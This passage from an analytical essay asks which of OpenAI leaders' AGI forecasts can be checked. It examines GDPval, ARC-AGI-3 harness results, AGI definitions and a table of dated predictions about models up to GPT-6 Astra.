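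In July Altman expected the singularity to be "awesome for the world", but in December he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had reluctantly come to support limits. According to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he described his confidence that developers could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without harm to people as "not super-high". Between the two interviews OpenAI had paused its most capable models and published its loss figures, which was consistent with his change in views.

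Altman also made a new economic forecast. At Stanford in 2024 he had imagined years of PhD-level AI with no detectable effect on growth. Now he said that AI would be "massively deflationary", that GDP might even fall, and that people's quality of life would still rise a lot. This is possible, because a product that becomes almost free adds little to GDP however useful it is. But neither strong nor weak growth would contradict this forecast.

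It is less clear who he thinks should set the limits. The November proposal was for an agreement between laboratories, and Stanciuc describes the podcast in the same way, but Sanders reports that he wanted governments to impose them. He said the limits need not be "a forever limit", because he thinks people will get smarter. Since the limits are defined relative to people, the same limit would allow a more capable machine if human abilities improved, with or without the help of AI. Someone would then have to measure human abilities as well as the machine's.

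## Which of the claims can be checked

Altman and Brockman's proposed limits would require somebody to measure both people and machines. Most of what OpenAI's leaders have said about AGI depends on the same kind of measurement, and there is usually no agreed way to do it.

A claim about AGI can be checked if it specifies what would make it true and by when, and if someone other than the speaker can test it against a public measure and report the result. Altman's forecast of AGI during President Trump's term gives a date but no fixed meaning for AGI. The goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 has a date and is fairly clear about what OpenAI wants to build, but the company would set and grade the test. Altman's claim that o3 had passed ARC-AGI was much easier to check, because the organizers had chosen both the puzzles and the 85% pass mark.

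A hedge can make a prediction impossible to check even when its terms are clearly defined. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. If none arrive, he will not have been wrong, because he said only that they might. A probability would make such predictions easier to check, since about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen.

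A claim that doesn't meet these conditions can still be true, and the speaker can have good reasons to believe it. But readers can't use its outcome to judge how far to trust the speaker's next forecast.

### Astra and most paid work

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra beside the Charter definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has a test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), that comes close to measuring the second half of that definition. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Among the occupations done mainly on a computer, these are the ones whose workers earn the most in total.

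Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by a person and by a model. Each comparison took more than an hour. Removing the labels did not fully hide who produced the work, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and Anthropic's often wrote in the first person. When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed 71% of the time.

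Scores on GDPval rose quickly. GPT-4o won or tied 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and the best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026).

The 84.9% counts both wins and ties, so it does not show directly that GPT-5.5 outperformed people. Graders preferred the human's work in the other 15.1% of comparisons, so the model won more often than it lost unless ties made up more than about 70% of comparisons, which seems unlikely. Under a stricter reading, "outperform" means winning more than half of the comparisons outright, which would require ties to be below about 35%. OpenAI's announcement does not report ties separately.

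Even a perfect score on GDPval would not meet the Charter definition. The 44 occupations it covers earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of the more than $10 trillion that all US employees earn. A model that does well on it could presumably do well in many other desk jobs, but GDPval excludes manual labor. It also excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, unwritten know-how or communication with other people, which take up much of an ordinary working day. Each request includes everything the model needs to know, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less context.

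OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists about 40 test results but no GDPval score for the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission for a company announcing the dawn of AGI. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) concluded that the published results left the Charter question open.

OpenAI may have thought that GDPval no longer separated its best models, since GPT-5.5 had beaten GPT-5.4 by only two points. But Patwardhan and colleagues had planned for that by proposing to replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

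Astra may have done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, and its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored about 80 Elo points below Sol. Elo is a rating system from chess that predicts how often each player will win from the gap between their ratings, and a gap of 80 points means graders would prefer Sol's work about 61% of the time. This compares only the two models, so Astra could trail Sol and still beat human experts comfortably.

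Astra did better on longer work, gaining about 80 points on another Artificial Analysis test, which uses projects that last several weeks and involve many linked tasks and thousands of files. These projects are closer to a job than a single seven-hour assignment is.

Harder tests give much lower scores. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in fields such as chip design, law, biology and trading, and the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance, so the test does not represent the whole economy. A low score would be evidence that a model is not AGI only if human professionals scored higher on the same tasks.

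The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is good enough for a client to accept. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. That same autumn, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied nearly half of its comparisons on GDPval. Both tests measure paid work and were run within weeks of each other, but their results suggested very different conclusions about how close AI was to doing that work. The 2.5% is too old to indicate what Astra would score.

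"Highly autonomous" is harder to test because the Charter does not specify whether it refers to what a system can do or to what its developer permits. Astra has less freedom than its abilities would allow. OpenAI says Astra fills routine gaps with sensible assumptions when a user does not reply, but waits for the user before consequential decisions. Separate software monitors the model and stops activity that looks unauthorized.

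If physical labor counts, Astra almost certainly falls short of the Charter definition. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, leads an early test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world, but planning a repair is much less than doing most of a plumber's work. If only computer work counts, the published evidence doesn't settle whether Astra meets the definition. I would guess from GPT-5.5's results that Astra beats most experts at short, well-specified tasks.

 

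### ARC-AGI from o3 to Astra

People outside OpenAI have run ARC-AGI from the start. The ARC Prize Foundation builds the test to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

After o3 scored 87.5% on the first version, the foundation released a harder one, and then a third. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second. The third replaces static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on this third version.

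Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry from one move to the next. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With those features and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, so most of its failures in the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had already worked out.

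The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol.

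The standard harness is better for ranking companies' models because it treats them all alike. The higher score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. In 2025, though, Altman stressed to Bloomberg that o3 got its result with "no custom work, just out of the box", and by that standard 62.7% is the closer equivalent to o3's result.

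ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves they needed to finish each level as its human baseline. With OpenAI's features on, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to separate people from AI for longer.

The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the third version of its test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation set the meaning of a high score in advance, which OpenAI's leaders did not do for AGI, though a skeptic might complain that it will always build another test.

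Published scores can also change. The Next Web, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures on the launch page after publication. Astra's listed rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back within days. OpenAI told Fortune that most tests vary by a few points from run to run. That is true, but an outsider can check a score only if the company records what it changed and why.

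### Smarter than humans in general

OpenAI's 2023 wording, "generally smarter than humans", includes no measure. The most direct attempt to supply one is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

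GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which fits Altman's complaint that it could not keep learning. Astra can save notes during long programming sessions and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat that as a workaround. They use "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one area, such as a very large working memory, hides a weakness in another. An employer might not care whether Astra uses notes or long-term memory if the notes work well enough.

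The ten abilities count equally, so a system could be superhuman at mathematics and still lose most of a tenth of the total for poor hearing. That makes the scheme a reasonable test of generality, but the weights are a choice, and different weights would give the same model a different score.

Astra's results on other tests are uneven in the way Brockman described in the spring. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that few people could solve. But when it did not answer Artificial Analysis's factual questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer about half the time instead of saying it did not know. Sol did so 92% of the time.

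The broad indexes that combine many tests compare models with one another and not with people, so they can't show that a model is smarter than humans. They do cast doubt on Brockman's suggestion that Astra could reasonably count as the first AGI, because if Astra's general ability made it AGI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was already available, very likely was too. OpenAI's own launch page gives Astra 61.2 and Fable 5.1 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead, 166 to 164, on the index of the research group Epoch AI.

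### The five levels and the $100 billion

Astra has a strong claim to Level 4, Innovators, on OpenAI's five-level scale. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra also improved a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for over 80 years. These are new discoveries, so they meet even the strictest published description of Level 4.

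The tests on the launch page don't measure Level 5, an AI that can do the work of an organization. None of them has a model run a business or other institution for months, dealing with staff, customers and suppliers. The scale never placed AGI at a particular level, so even a confirmed Level 4 would not show whether AGI had been reached.

The reported $100 billion test fits a single model badly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and by November 17 GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken it at a 20% lower price. GPT-6 Astra would have needed about $1.3 billion in profit a day to reach $100 billion in those 75 days. The test makes more sense for all of OpenAI's systems together over many years, but then it measures the company's prospects more than any machine's abilities.

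### The dated claims

OpenAI's leaders have made several forecasts with dates. Two were due by September 2026, and two more are due at the end of the year.

| Claim | Due | Who can judge | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output (Altman, January 2025) | End of 2025 | Anyone for the first part, economists for the second | Agents arrived; the effect on output is unproven |
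| Systems that can figure out novel insights will "likely" arrive (Altman, June 2025) | End of 2026 | Specialists and proof-checking software | Came true |
| "AI research interns" that meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers (Pachocki, October 2025) | September 2026 | OpenAI | Plausible, but the wording sets no standard |
| An internal system that Altman would call AGI (August 2026) | End of 2026 | Altman | Open |
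| AGI during President Trump's term (Altman, 2025) | January 2029 | Nobody, until he names a definition | Open |
| A "fully automated AI researcher" (Pachocki, October 2025) | March 2028 | OpenAI | Open |

The forecast about agents, from "Reflections", was half right. Operator and similar products came out in 2025, and companies used them for real work. Evidence that they changed what companies produce is thinner. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 85% of its own staff used its coding agent every week, and that its finance team had reviewed 24,771 tax forms two weeks faster than the year before. But OpenAI was describing its own product, the report came after the forecast's deadline, and saving time on a task does not necessarily raise a company's output. Altman also wrote only that this "may" happen, so he would not have been wrong even if no agents had appeared.

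Altman's forecast about new insights is the clearest success. GPT-5.5 found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some pattern is bound to appear in it, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed it. Sol then solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and Astra later produced results about prime numbers. Altman had expected discoveries only in limited cases and small ways, so he was too cautious. Mathematical results are unusually easy to check because anyone can verify a proof without trusting the company that produced it.

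### Whether OpenAI has its research intern

Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), a Japanese report from August 30, described Astra as already having the abilities of an AI research intern. If so, OpenAI met its goal slightly early. The goal required only that the interns "meaningfully" accelerate the company's researchers. Earlier models did a significant part of the supervision in Astra's training, which is some evidence that AI was accelerating them.

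OpenAI's safety framework sets a more definite standard. Under its April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put Sol below that level. This is compatible with the intern claim, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer and Astra came after Sol.

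Pachocki's goal was to speed people up, so a fair test would compare two groups of OpenAI's researchers, one with the AI and one without, over several months of similar projects. OpenAI could run the test, and an outside auditor could check the figures.

The framework would also make the 2028 goal easier to check. One sign of the framework's highest level for self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI could define the automated researcher this way. People would still argue about what counts as a generation, but far less than they argue about AGI.

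Altman's forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 can fail only if the year ends without his claiming to have one. The September pause in training and testing OpenAI's most capable models may have made that outcome more likely. If he makes the claim, he could strengthen it by saying which definition of AGI he is using and letting outsiders test the system.

### Whether "little immediate effect" can fail

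Altman's best-known forecast, that AGI will arrive and change surprisingly little at first, has no date. It is about the period just after AGI arrives, so testing it requires accepting an arrival date. If Brockman is right about Astra, AGI arrived in September 2026.

Three months is too short to test the forecast. Economic statistics also lag behind a technology's abilities, which is why Patwardhan and colleagues measured the abilities directly. At the DealBook Summit, Altman said there might be little change in the first couple of years and then perhaps a lot. A checkable version would be that US output per hour will grow by no more than 3% in each of the two years after September 2026. Its long-run growth rate is roughly 2% a year. The 3% limit is arbitrary, but if Altman agreed to it in advance, official statistics could show that he was wrong.

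Even then, a calm economy could mean either that Altman is right that AGI has arrived and matters little at first, or that Goertzel and Bach are right that it has not arrived. Statistics on jobs and growth cannot distinguish these explanations, because they would look the same in both cases, but a direct test of what Astra can do could. If Astra outperformed experts across most paid work while the economy barely moved, that would be strong evidence for Altman's view. If it did not outperform them, his forecast would remain untested. This is another reason the missing GDPval score matters.
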